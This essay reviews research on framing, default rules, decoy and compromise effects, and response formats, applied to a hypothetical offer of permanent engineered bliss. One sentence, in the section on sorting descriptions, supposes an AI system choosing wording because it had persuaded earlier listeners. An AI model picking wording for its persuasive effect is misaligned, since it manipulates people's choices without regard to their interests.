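She may also treat the offer as a moral question, for example whether it would be wrong to leave her children for it. Wording affects moral judgments too. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 people and found a framing effect of d = 0.50, which shrank after correction for publication bias.

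### Descriptions of things nobody has tried

People have bought beef and known someone who was ill, so they can draw on experience when a choice about food or medical treatment is described to them. They may have no earlier opinion about a new technology such as engineered bliss, so the wording of the offer could influence them more.

An experiment in *Replication Rate, Framing, and Format Affect Attitudes and Decisions about Science Claims* comes close to this situation because participants chose between two drugs with made-up names, Ansulfazor and Trocamazor. They learned a replication rate, which is how often attempts to repeat a scientific result succeed. Some saw it in positive terms and others in negative terms. For instance, a 92% success rate is also an 8% failure rate. Each group had about 50 people.

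| Replication rate | Chose Trocamazor, positive wording | Chose Trocamazor, negative wording |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 62% | 54% |
| 43% | 80% | 43% |
| 81% | 90% | 49% |
| 92% | 93% | 42% |

The gap was significant at every rate except 8%, and at 92% it was as large as the one in the original disease problem. It remained when the numbers were simpler. When people read the rate as "2 of 5", 81% chose Trocamazor after the positive wording and 46% after the negative one. The groups were small, so the exact figures may be imprecise, but the participants had never heard of either drug and so had no experience to make their answers more consistent across the two wordings.

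Tversky and Kahneman report a related result from an unpublished study by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, about a hypothetical vaccine that cut the chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine less when it was described as working in half of all cases than when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally likely virus strains with identical symptoms. The protection is the same, but the second description lets people think they have completely removed a danger. The phrase "an end to suffering" appeals for the same reason. A presenter could also say that bliss removes one of several things that can go badly in a life, since a person in permanent bliss might still fail at her work or neglect her friends.

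Experience seems to weaken these effects. Kühberger reports a finding by Poor and Isaac (2023) that attribute framing shrinks or vanishes when people can try a product as well as read about it. That would help little with permanent bliss, because any trial would be temporary.

Names for new things raise a further difficulty because each name draws attention to a different feature. A company can call meat grown from animal cells "cultured" or "lab-grown", and an engineer can call a machine that takes carbon dioxide out of the air an "artificial tree". Communication researchers call this emphasis framing, and it differs from describing the same outcome as 200 saved or 400 dead. In Druckman's example, a politician can present government help for the poor as a humanitarian act or as public spending. It is both, so someone who supports it under the first description and opposes it under the second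 has not made an arithmetic mistake. In a 2011 count of 380 framing papers, about 60% studied emphasis and only about 20% studied equivalent descriptions. Most descriptions a presenter could give of bliss differ in emphasis.

### Whether sensitivity to wording is an error

The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie think that people who respond differently to two logically equivalent descriptions are often too quickly judged to be making an error, because a listener can learn something from the speaker's choice of description. *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) proposes a stricter standard than logical equivalence. Two descriptions are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to her decision from the speaker's choice between them.

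*Framing Effects and Rationality*, by Sher and McKenzie, describes a dice experiment that shows how the inference works. Some participants rolled a die with one black side and five white ones, and others rolled a die with five black sides and one white. The dice were weighted so that the results could surprise them. After six rolls, the participants reported what had happened. When black and white had each come up three times, 83% of those with the mostly white die said how often black had come up, compared with 36% of those with the mostly black die. People tend to mention whatever turned up more often than they expected.

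A listener can draw inferences from this habit. Suppose she thinks the speaker is equally likely to have either die, and she hears "black came up three times out of six". By Bayes' rule, the probability that the speaker had the mostly white die is 0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 0.36), or 70%. If she instead hears "white came up three times out of six", the probability is 0.17 ÷ (0.17 + 0.64), or 21%. She is right to draw different conclusions from the two reports, even though they are logically equivalent.

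The same reasoning applies to medicine. Speakers are more likely to mention a treatment's mortality rate when it is higher than usual, and listeners infer this. A patient who doesn't know the usual rate therefore has some reason to like a treatment less when her doctor cites its mortality rate. Sher and McKenzie also had participants describe a research team to a supervisor. Participants were much more likely to report the team's success rate if they had read that the team was excellent, and its failure rate if they had read that it was incompetent, even though the numbers were the same. A positive description can therefore work as an implicit recommendation.

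In two experiments with 1,593 participants, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026, *How syntax promotes stereotypes*) tested whether people who are better at picking up such hints are more affected by wording. In the first, participants read a report of evidence that girls and boys do equally well in mathematics. Some read that girls do as well as boys, which hints that boys set the standard, and others read that boys do as well as girls. Everyone then had to choose which sex was naturally more skilled. Holmes and colleagues measured skill with hints by asking about a journalist with private prejudices about two invented peoples. People who had picked the sex that the report used as the standard got 80% of these questions right, and the others got 70%. The link is modest, but it was stronger than the link with reflective thinking or any other ability measured.

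Readers can pick up a hint without having a good reason to follow it. Among the 29% of participants who did not name the comparison as an influence on their judgment, 77% chose boys after reading that girls do as well as boys, compared with 35% after reading the reverse. These readers had just seen evidence of equality from about seven million test scores, and they could learn at most something about the writer from the word order. The gap was smaller among those who did name the comparison, at 51% against 29%. In the second experiment, naming the comparison reduced the effect only when the sentence involved a stereotype that readers might want to reject.

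The information argument is strongest for single facts, where Sher and McKenzie claim that the hint justifies the direction of the effect but make no such claim about its size. For the disease problem, they say "we do not know" whether the hint matters. Their preliminary evidence comes from participants who read a full description of both programmes, said which they preferred, and then described the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it by the number saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. By Bayes' rule again, a committee member who at first thinks either preference equally likely should put the chance that the writer favours the sure programme at 63% after reading "saved" and 27% after reading "die".

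This is a weak hint about the opinion of a stranger who knows nothing about the disease beyond what the committee member has read. It could reasonably break a tie between the two programmes, which save the same number of lives on average, but DeKay and colleagues found similar effects with unequal options. The hint also disappears if a listener knows that the wording was chosen at random, as it is in experiments. The evidence best supports the view that people apply a sensible habit of conversation to situations where it tells them little, and often give it more weight than it deserves.

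The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez (2022) defends some framing effects even when the listener learns nothing from the speaker. As Kühberger summarises the argument, it can be rational to value one thing differently under different descriptions while knowing that they describe the same thing. His example is Agamemnon, the king in Greek tragedy who must decide whether to sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon can see the killing as obedience to Artemis or as the murder of his child, and each description gives him a different reason that doesn't rest on confusion.

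Kühberger doubts that this defence covers equivalent numbers. A project with a 70% chance of success has a 30% chance of failure, and it is hard to name a reason for wanting it under one description and refusing it under the other. Bermúdez's argument is more persuasive about Agamemnon, because obedience and murder are considerations a person could weigh against each other. But it doesn't help an observer who wants to know what Agamemnon prefers, because if he would kill under one description and refuse under the other, whoever chose the description has decided for him.

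### Sorting the descriptions of bliss

The table compares four ways to describe the woman's offer, assuming that the procedure is safe and permanent.

| Description | What it gets right | What it assumes or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A medical treatment | A technology would act on her body to change how she feels | Assumes that she has something to cure |
| An end to suffering | She would never be miserable again | Leaves out everything else that might end |
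| A permanent drug state | The feeling would come from the technology and not from events in her life | Suggests addiction or damage, which the offer rules out |
| The loss of her present life | Her work and relationships might not go on as before | Suggests death, and assumes that little of value would survive |

These descriptions differ partly in which facts about the offer they include. The woman needs to know that the bliss would be permanent, that technology would cause it whatever happened around her, and whether she could still look after her children, finish her work and recognise her friends. If people accept "lasting happiness" but refuse once they hear that nobody can reverse it, they have learned something about the option, so their change of mind is not a framing effect. A fair description includes these facts even if fewer people then accept. Where a fact is unsettled, such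 as whether a person in permanent bliss would still care for her children, the presenter has to tell her so, even if it is tempting to leave the question out.

Other differences are only in wording. "You will keep all your memories" means the same as "you will lose none of your memories", and "for the rest of your life" means the same as "until you die". Someone who accepted one wording and refused the other would probably agree, on seeing both, that the offer was the same. This check is informal, and defining a frame exactly takes more care. Presenters can deal with many of these cases by giving both wordings, as Druckman did with the 200 survivors and the 400 deaths.

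The contested cases are harder because "treatment" and "drug" don't combine into one complete description that the presenter could restore. Calling bliss a treatment implies that ordinary unhappiness is a disorder, which many people deny. Calling it a drug state implies that the happiness is in some way counterfeit, which is one of the points philosophers disagree about when they discuss such offers. Whether the woman imagines a machine or a pill may matter in the same way. "The loss of your present life" raises the question of whether the person who wakes up in bliss would still be her in the sense she cares about. Each wording points to a consideration that she might endorse after thinking about it, as Bermúdez would expect, so the presenter can't discard it as noise, but also can't use only one wording without taking a side.

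The presenter could describe the procedure more plainly, saying that it would permanently change her brain, that she would feel intense well-being whatever happened, that she would feel no distress, including the distress that now warns her when something is wrong, and that nobody could undo it. The presenter could add that some people see this as a cure, and others as an intoxication or as the end of the life they value, and give the reasons for each view. This description would be longer and less attractive than "an end to suffering", and the order of its sentences would still affect which reasons she thought of first.

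Sher and McKenzie's argument also affects how the woman should interpret the wording of the offer. If a friend who had studied the procedure called it an end to suffering, she could reasonably take that as a recommendation. But in one of their experiments, participants asked to persuade someone to choose the sure programme were more likely to pick the "saved" wording than those asked to promote the gamble. If an AI system chose the phrase because earlier listeners had accepted the offer after hearing it, the phrase would be evidence of what persuades people, not of whether bliss would be good for her.

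## Choosing the default and the starting point

Some people will not reply, however carefully the presenter words the offer. They may not read it, put off the decision, or not know what they think. The presenter therefore has to set a default for them. Under an opt-in rule, people who don't reply keep their ordinary lives, while under an opt-out rule they enter permanent bliss.

In most experiments the default is also the status quo, the state a person is already in. With bliss the two can differ, because under an opt-out rule the woman would still be living her ordinary life, but the default would be to replace it with bliss. This matters because defaults affect choices in several ways, only some of which depend on where a person starts.

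### Three ways a default affects a choice

The simplest reason people keep a default is that doing so takes no work, while changing it may mean reading, comparing options and filling in a form. *Default pull* (2012) separates people who find that a change would take too much time or money from people who never notice that they have to act.

A default can also look like advice. McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein tested this in *Recommendations implicit in policy defaults* (2006) with four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. Participants who played policymakers were more likely to make organ donation the default if they were willing to be donors themselves. Other participants, who learned only which default a policymaker had picked, inferred from a donor default that the policymaker thought people ought to be donors. In *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust*, McKenzie,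 Liersch and Sher take the argument that listeners can reasonably learn something from a speaker's choice of words and extend it to defaults.

*People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options* reports a later experiment with 602 Americans that added a condition with no default. Participants still drew conclusions about the policymaker's attitudes. They also saw an opt-in rule, which leaves people unenrolled by default, as closer to having no default than an opt-out rule, which enrolls them. An opt-in rule for bliss would therefore probably seem neutral, while an opt-out rule would probably seem like a recommendation.

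A default may not be a recommendation, however. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2018) describes work by Margaret Neale and three colleagues, who tested the common assumption that people use defaults when they try to influence others. They found that people do not do this reliably, so a default may only reflect how somebody happened to design a form.

The third route is a shift in the reference point, the starting point from which prospect theory measures gains and losses. Suppose bliss would give a woman 10 units of happiness but take away 6 units of other things she values, such as her work and friendships. An outsider comparing the two would pick bliss for her. But if losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, as in the disease problem, and we leave out the theory's other adjustments, her choice depends on where she starts. Starting from ordinary life, she would gain 10 and lose 13.5,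 so she refuses bliss. Starting from bliss, she would gain 6 by leaving and lose 22.5, so she stays.

A man who values the happiness at 6 and everything else at 10 also stays where he starts. Judged from outside, ordinary life is better for him, but if he starts in bliss, leaving would gain him 10 and the lost happiness would count as 13.5, so he stays there too. On this simple model, anyone who values the side they prefer less than 2.25 times as much as the other stays wherever they start.

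### Status quo bias and its replication

William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the term "status quo bias" in 1988 for the tendency to favour the present state because it is the present state. They asked people to make imaginary decisions, including how a national commission should divide its budget between safer cars and safer highways. Some people chose among four ways of dividing the money. Others had options that were the same in substance, but they read that the commission already spent 70% on cars and 30% on highways, and chose between keeping this division and changing it by various amounts.

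Six questions offered four options each. For 17 of those 24 options, people chose the option most often when it was the status quo, less often when the question had no status quo, and least often when it was a change from something else. Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that a candidate who would tie a rival if neither held the office would win 59% to 41% as the incumbent.

In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with 311 Americans and, a year later, with another 316. They estimate that the original study had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported, so it was worth repeating. The bias appeared in the questions about the safety budget, an inheritance to invest and a choice of college jobs, and was strongest for the budget. If 20% of people chose a division of the budget when it was a change, the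 weakest effect in the first round would mean about 38% chose it when it was already in place.

The fourth question asked people which colour they wanted for a car they had ordered. Samuelson and Zeckhauser had found a clear status quo bias for every colour, but Xiao and colleagues found no consistent one. They suggest this may be because a buyer can change the colour just by telling the dealer and knows exactly what she will get, whereas someone who moves to another college has to rebuild a social life and cannot know whether the job will suit her.

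If that explanation is right, the woman should feel a strong pull toward her ordinary life, because nobody can tell her from experience what permanent bliss is like. Part of the pull is sensible, since she can refuse now and accept later but can never go back once she accepts. Good reasons probably don't explain all of it, because Samuelson and Zeckhauser found status quo bias even in questions that ruled out the costs of switching. Philosophers have tried to isolate the rest by reversing the experience machine, asking people to imagine that they are already inside and to say whether they would leave.

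### The size of default effects

Some default effects outside the laboratory are very large. In the early 1990s, New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers choose between car insurance with a full right to sue and cheaper insurance with a limited right. Pennsylvania made the full right the default, and 75% of drivers kept it. New Jersey made the limited right the default, and only 20% paid for the full one. Hartman and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 electricity customers, including one group with much more reliable service than another. About 60% of each group preferred their current service, and fewer than 6% preferred the other group's.

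These groups may have differed in other ways, but an employer's pension reform allows a cleaner comparison. *Incorporating Employee Heterogeneity Into Default Rules for Retirement Plan Selection* studied a large employer that replaced a pension based on salary and service with an individual savings account, and let existing employees choose between them. Employees who made no choice moved to the new plan if they were under 45 and stayed in the old one otherwise. People just under and just over 45 are much alike in other ways, so a sudden jump in enrollment at that age must come mainly from the default. Making a plan the default raised the chance that employees ended up in it by 60 percentage points.

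Defaults also affect different people differently. In *Different defaults affect different groups differently*, Jochem de Bresser and Marike Knoef (2025) asked Dutch people whether they would keep their pension contributions as they were, suspend them or double them, for one, three or five years. Making a three-year suspension the default raised the share choosing it by 22 percentage points, and making a three-year doubling the default had a similar effect. The suspension default most influenced people with low incomes and high pension entitlements, who arguably had good reason to save less. The doubling default most influenced patient people, people who do not procrastinate and, above all, impulsive people. It would be hard to guess in advance which groups each default would influence most.

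Published studies may exaggerate these effects because of publication bias. In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults with 73,675 participants and found a d of 0.68, about the size of the wording effect in the disease problem. Effects were larger when people saw the default as advice or as the status quo. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 400 results on nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding anything. The average d was 0.43, and defaults had larger effects than most other nudges. Maximilian Maier and colleagues then corrected the same data for publication bias, and the average fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

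Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided selective publication by collecting all 126 trials that two large American "nudge units" had run, published or not. The average nudge in these trials raised the share of people doing what its designers wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small trials made worse.

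Neither correction shows that defaults are weak. Maier's average combines defaults with reminders, labels and other nudges, and the effects still varied widely after the correction. The nudge units hardly ever changed a default. The true average effect of defaults is therefore uncertain, and probably lower than 0.68. Well-designed individual studies, such as the one on the pension reform, are a better guide than the pooled figure. The studies closest to the offer of bliss are trials with seriously ill patients.

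### Defaults in end-of-life care

An advance directive is a document in which a person says what medical care she wants if she becomes unable to decide. In 2013, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues reported a trial in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals* with 132 patients aged fifty or over who had incurable chest diseases, mostly lung disease. Each patient received one of three legally valid forms at random. One had an X already marked beside care aimed at relieving pain and suffering, another had an X beside care aimed at extending life, and the third had no marks. Patients could cross out an X and initial another option. They knew the forms were assigned at random.

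| Answer on the completed form | Comfort preselected | Nothing preselected | Life extension preselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort as the main goal, first trial | 77% | 61% | 43% |
| No feeding tube, first trial | 54% | 45% | 26% |
| No resuscitation, first trial | 42% | 32% | 20% |
| Comfort as the main goal, second trial | 63.5% | 49.5% | 37.5% |

After 95 patients had returned their forms, a researcher phoned them, explained the default, read their choices back and asked if they wanted to change anything. Two did, but one changed only the person he had named to decide for him and the other never sent in a new form, so no recorded choice about care changed. Two months later, patients in all three groups were about equally satisfied with their planning.

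Halpern and colleagues conclude that many seriously ill patients have no deep-seated preference about this care. That is reasonable, because the forms were assigned at random and the share choosing comfort still differed by 34 points between them. The phone call is weaker evidence that patients were content with their answers. By then each had signed a form, and a new one needed two witnesses or a notary, so the old answer had itself become a default. Either way, telling patients about the default afterwards did not undo its effect.

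The trial was small, and 37 patients never returned a form. The last row of the table comes from the second trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), which enrolled 515 patients at 20 clinics. Only 264 of them returned valid forms. If everyone else is counted as not choosing comfort, the shares are 33.9%, 28.5% and 22.0%, still in the same order. The default had no measurable effect on time spent out of hospital, quality of life, place of death or the cost of hospital care. In *Ethics of Default Options for Advance Directives* (2020), Scott Halpern says that his team had expected a comfort default to bring some such benefits. An advance directive apparently leaves many decisions to doctors and families, whereas agreeing to permanent bliss would leave them none.

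Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Structuring healthcare advance directives*, ran a similar experiment with 179 patients with advanced cancer in China, where far fewer wanted comfort care to begin with. When comfort care was listed first but not preselected, 16.3% chose it, and when it was preselected, 32.6% did. The patients knew their answers would not affect their treatment. The default also appeared to affect how firmly they held to their answers. Of those with the comfort default, 30.2% wanted their relatives to be bound by their choices, compared with 6.0% of those with the life-extension default.

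A form with nothing preselected still has a default. If an American patient marks no goal and later cannot speak for herself, relatives and doctors decide, and routine care tends toward extending life.

People with strong preferences can still reject a default. When the United States introduced Medicare Part D, its public drug insurance scheme, the standard plan made people pay the first $250 of their costs each year, but Halpern and colleagues point out that most people chose plans without that charge. In their own trial, 43% of patients rejected the preselected life extension and chose comfort. A woman who is certain that she does not want bliss would probably refuse it under most defaults, provided she noticed when she had to opt out.

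### Five rules for an offer of bliss

Under an **opt-in** rule, nobody enters bliss by staying silent. The rule fails people who would have wanted bliss but never ask, perhaps because they are too ill, busy or depressed to apply. Most of them can still ask later, though some will suffer or die first. A few people might enter without much thought, saying yes because they believe the system is recommending it.

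An **opt-out** rule would put the largest number of people in bliss without their knowledge. If a million people got the notice and 5% never opened it, 50,000 would enter permanent bliss without having heard of the offer. Others would mean to refuse but miss the deadline, or be too ill or confused to respond. Some would take the default as expert advice. The woman's reference point would still be her ordinary life, so loss aversion would push her to refuse, but only if she thought about the offer. Comparing acceptance under the two rules gives a rough idea of how many people's outcomes depend on which rule is chosen. The usual defence of defaults, made by Halpern and colleagues, is that they lead people gently, "without restricting any options". That defence fails here because a person in permanent bliss cannot correct the mistake later, as an employee in the wrong pension plan often can.

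A **forced choice** requires everyone to say yes or no. Nobody is assigned an outcome because they never saw the offer, but people without a preference must still answer, and some would tick yes to finish the form. More time to think may not help them much. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* reports a randomised trial with seriously ill hospital patients, in which those encouraged to deliberate made the same choices about life support as those who had to answer on instinct. A forced choice also needs a rule for anyone who refuses to answer. If refusal means ordinary life, the rule is opt-in with a reminder, and the people who enter bliss without having decided are those who said yes because it was easier.

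A trial period that continues unless stopped is the rule most likely to keep people who never chose permanence. Marketers rely on something similar when they offer a full refund. Xiao and colleagues describe how the product becomes the buyer's status quo, and she then gives up the refund to keep it. With bliss, all three routes would favour staying, because leaving would take effort, the presenter would seem to expect people to continue, and they would count their losses from the state of bliss. The man who values happiness at 6 and the rest of his life at 10 would stay, although he had agreed only to a week. Almost everyone else might stay too, because people in intense well-being would have little urge to look for the way out, and bliss might dull the concerns that would have made them leave. A trial that ended by itself, and required a new request after some time back in ordinary life,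 would remove the effort of leaving and the implied advice to stay, but people would still remember how bliss felt.

If an offer is repeated until a person accepts, even a small chance of accepting by mistake adds up, because only a yes ends the series. The offer also looks better on a bad day, so a woman who would accept only on her worst days would eventually receive it on one of them. The people most likely to end up in bliss against their usual judgment are those whose moods vary most and those who get tired of saying no. Never asking again would be unfair to someone whose view really changes, but she could make the request herself.

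## Choosing the alternatives and the form of the question

Besides the wording and the default, a presenter has to choose which alternatives to show with the offer and what kind of answer to ask for. If the woman has a settled ranking, the list of alternatives should make little difference. Suppose she prefers her ordinary life to permanent bliss. A third option may suit her better than either, but it gives her no reason to switch from ordinary life to bliss. In a population with settled rankings, a new option can draw people away from the existing options but cannot increase the number who choose any of them. Economists call this requirement regularity, and people sometimes violate it.

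### Adding an option that almost nobody picks

In 1982 Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported what marketing researchers now call the attraction effect. Suppose people are choosing between two options, and a third is added that is clearly worse than one of them but not clearly worse than the other. Hardly anyone picks this third option, known as a decoy, but more people pick the option that is clearly better than it.

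Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, offered people a 73% chance to win $197 or a 28% chance to win $516. Of those who saw only these two gambles, 14% chose the $516 gamble. A second group was also offered a 23% chance to win $507, which has both worse odds and a smaller prize than the $516 gamble. Only 2 of the 127 people in this group chose the added gamble, but 28% chose the $516 gamble.

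One explanation is that the extra option changes which rate of exchange looks good. Suppose one car does 25 miles per gallon for $25,000 and another does 35 for $35,000. Each extra mile per gallon costs $1,000. If the list also has a car that does 36 for $42,000, the next mile per gallon costs $7,000, and the $35,000 car looks like a bargain. Buyers can only work this out if both features are numbers. Frederick and colleagues therefore suspected that the effect would disappear when people saw or tasted a feature, and they tested the same kinds of choices both ways.

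| Choice | How people learned about the options | Chose the target without the decoy | Chose the target with the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | Odds as percentages | 14% | 28% |
| Gambles | Odds as the shaded part of a wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Televisions | Picture quality as a rating | 33% | 57% |
| Televisions | Picture quality as a photograph | 53% | 35% |
| Grape or cherry drink | Tasting, with watered-down grape as the decoy | 53% | 39% |

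(The target is the option that beats the decoy.) The two falls in the table narrowly missed statistical significance, and the one for televisions did not recur in a larger online study. The absence of an attraction effect was more consistent. Frederick and colleagues found no significant attraction effect in 27 studies where people could experience at least one feature directly, but found the effect in four of five comparisons where every feature was a bare number. In the only significant result among the 27, adding a picture of "Duck Fart Spring Water" to a list cut the share of people choosing an ordinary spring water from 70% to 52%, which Frederick and colleagues call a repulsion effect.

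Yang and Lynn reached a similar conclusion in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014). They tried 91 times to produce the effect, across 23 kinds of product, and got 11 reliable results, far fewer than their samples should have yielded if the effect were general. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect much smaller.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect depends on people noticing that the decoy is worse and not already knowing which of the other two options they want. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) quote them as expecting the decoy's effect to be "muted" in people with clear preferences, and add that experimenters had studied the effect only in people close to indifference. The reply is a large concession, since shoppers often know what they want. But Huber and his colleagues name unfamiliarity as one source of weak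 preferences, so the effect may still apply to engineered bliss, which is less familiar than most options.

Later work supports parts of both positions. For *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a journal accept their plan before they collected data from 2,293 Americans. They varied the order and layout of the options and whether the features appeared as numbers or bar graphs. In 23 of 24 combinations, people chose the target significantly more often than its competitor, on average about 1.5 times as often. The effect was weaker with bar graphs and when the competitor stood between the target and the decoy. It was less reliable for the apartments, cars and laptops whose ratings Hasan and colleagues had made up, reaching significance in only 11 of the 24 combinations. They also describe a 2021 study by Trendl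 and colleagues that found no attraction effect when people chose among films by title.

Whether a decoy draws people towards the option it resembles may depend on whether the options differ in amount or in kind. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2023), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, showed people photographs of olive oil bottles in which a bigger bottle cost more. Between a full big bottle and a full small one, 42.5% chose the big one. When the photograph also contained a decoy, a big bottle with less oil in it, 69.9% chose the full big bottle. But when the options differed in qualities such as colour, which nobody perceives as more or less of something, decoys made people avoid the option that the decoy resembled. Brendl and colleagues accept that this rule has exceptions. The shaded part of a wheel is also an amount, but the decoy had no effect there.

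The measured effect of a decoy also depends on which share researchers calculate. Suppose 40 people out of 100 choose bliss and 60 choose ordinary life. After the presenter adds a worse form of bliss as a decoy, 40 choose bliss, 50 ordinary life and 10 the decoy. Bliss's share of those choosing either bliss or ordinary life has risen from 40% to 44%, but its share of all 100 people is still 40%. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found that decoys reliably raise the share of the option they are meant to favor relative to its rival, but only weakly raise its share of all choices. The share of all choices matters more if people can receive what they choose.

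### The option in the middle

People also tend to favour whichever option lies between two extremes, which researchers call the compromise effect. In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Tversky reported that people split evenly between a $170 camera and a $240 camera. When they were also offered a $470 model, 57% chose the $240 camera, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. The middle camera's share rose, even though a new option should have taken buyers from both existing ones. People who pick the middle give up a little on price and a little on quality, which is easier to justify than giving up a lot on one of them.

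The evidence for this effect is less contested. *A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) covers 142 experimental results and finds the pattern robust. *The Impact of Research Design on the Compromise Effect*, by Neumann, Sinha and Böckenholt, reports that the size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers set up the experiment and hardly at all on who takes part.

Whether an option seems extreme also depends on the list. *Seemingly More Extreme* reports, across nine studies with 9,671 people, that people choose objectively more extreme options from longer lists. A long list usually has several options near each end, so no single one stands out.

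### Judging one option or two

Decoys and middle options affect people who see several options at once. The psychologist Christopher Hsee (1998) studied people who see only one. In one experiment, some people judged an overfilled small cup of ice cream and others judged an underfilled large cup that held more. Those who judged the small cup valued their serving more highly.

The reference entry *Less is better effect* summarises another experiment, about two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 pieces, all intact, and the other had 40, of which 31 were intact and nine were broken. People who saw only one set offered about $33 for the smaller set and about $23 for the larger one. People who saw both offered slightly more for the larger set, about $32 compared with $30.

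Hsee explains this by evaluability, meaning how easily a person can tell whether a given value of a feature is good or bad. Someone looking at one set has little idea whether 31 good pieces is a lot, but she knows that broken dishes are bad, so she bases her price on the broken ones. With both sets in front of her, she can see which has more good pieces. On this account, people who judge an option alone rely on the features that are easy to evaluate, even if others matter more to them.

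Vonasch, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *"Less Is Better" in Separate Evaluations Versus "More Is Better" in Joint Evaluations*, repeated three of Hsee's studies with 403 people. The results appear in *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk abstract from the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science. People who judged one option alone again valued the lesser one more, with d values of 0.99, 0.32 and 0.76, compared with 0.70, 0.74 and 0.97 in the original. Hsee's other finding, that people prefer the larger option when they see both, received weaker support. So there is good evidence that people judging one option rely on features that are easy to judge, but showing them two options side by side may correct this less reliably than Hsee's account implies.

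Some features of bliss are hard to judge in isolation, and others are easy. If the presenter tells the woman that it would be three times as intense as the best week of her life, she can't easily tell whether that is a lot for a technology of this kind, or whether twice as intense would be nearly as good. Its length is also hard to grasp, since thirty years and fifty years of a feeling she has never had may sound much the same. But she knows at once that it would be bad if bliss cut her off from her friends or from reality. If evaluability works here as it does with dinnerware, she will weigh the lost contact heavily when she judges bliss alone, and weigh intensity more when she sees a weaker version beside it.

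That doesn't make the joint judgment more accurate. Hsee and Jiao Zhang later described a distinction bias, in which people comparing two options overestimate how much the difference would matter to them once they lived with only one. A person in permanent bliss would not keep comparing it with a weaker kind. Comparing them beforehand helps her understand the scale, but it may also persuade her to give something up for a difference she would never notice.

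### Choosing, pricing, rating and turning down

Even with the same list, the woman may answer differently if the presenter asks for a different kind of answer. Slovic gives two main reasons in his 1995 review of constructed preferences.

People give more weight to a feature when it is on the same scale as their answer, an effect called compatibility. In an experiment by Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky, people predicted the market value of companies from an earlier market value in dollars and a ranking by profit. Those answering in dollars relied more on the dollar figure, and those answering with a rank relied more on the ranking. Compatibility is also why people overprice bets with large prizes, as in the preference reversals reported in 1971.

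The other reason is prominence. People who choose between options tend to pick the one that is better on the most important feature, whereas people who adjust one option until it equals another have to trade features off. Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic asked about two road safety programmes in a country with about 600 traffic deaths a year. One would reduce deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other would reduce them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When people chose, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same figures with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally good. Someone who filled in $40 million for the first programme implied that they would prefer the second if the first cost $55 million. Judged this way, only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives.

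The same thing could happen with bliss. Suppose the presenter asks the woman how intense bliss would have to be, from 1 to 10, to make up for losing touch with her friends, and she says 8. The procedure would deliver 10, so her answer implies that she wants it. But if the presenter asked her directly whether she wants it, she might think first of her friends and refuse. Neither answer is obviously mistaken. The scale led her to treat losing touch with her friends as a loss that enough pleasure could make up for, which she may not believe, and the direct question let her decide on one consideration before weighing the others.

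Compatibility suggests that other forms of the question would favour other features. Asking how many years of ordinary life she would trade for a year of bliss draws attention to length, while asking her to rate how happy she expects to be draws attention to intensity. The neighbour, who cares most about never being miserable again, might say yes when asked directly but offer surprisingly few years when asked to trade.

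The evidence is weaker on whether to ask people what they accept or what they reject. In 1993 Eldar Shafir described two parents in a custody dispute, one average in every respect and the other with strong advantages and strong drawbacks. When he asked who should get the child, 64% picked the second parent. When he asked who should be denied the child, 55% also picked the second parent. Shafir argued that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject. Bliss resembles the second parent because it has a very large advantage and very large drawbacks, so on this account people would be more likely to pick it when asked to choose and more likely to rule it out when asked to reject. But Many Labs 2, a large collaboration, repeated the custody problem and did not reproduce the effect. Shafir replied that its version had important limitations. A presenter shouldn't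 count on the difference, though asking some people each way would take little extra effort.

### Three comparisons for an offer of bliss

These experiments used products, gambles and imaginary policies, so applying them to bliss is a prediction.

When people choose only between bliss and ordinary life, there is no decoy or middle option. The main question is whether the presenter names ordinary life as an option or leaves it as whatever happens if the person refuses. People pricing a mug hardly ever thought of what else they could do with the money, and someone who reads only about bliss may similarly overlook what she would keep by refusing. Listing her work and friendships beside the offer should therefore lower acceptance somewhat, although this is a modest extrapolation. Because the two options differ in so many ways, a refusal doesn't show which difference mattered. Researchers can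 better isolate what mattered by asking people to compare two equally pleasant lives.

The safest prediction is that fewer people will choose permanent bliss when a milder or reversible version is also offered. Some of those who would choose permanent bliss over ordinary life will like the new version better. The compromise effect also draws people to the milder version, because it lies between the other two options. Most of this drop would not be a framing effect. Someone who switches to a version she can leave may have wanted that all along but couldn't choose it from the shorter list.

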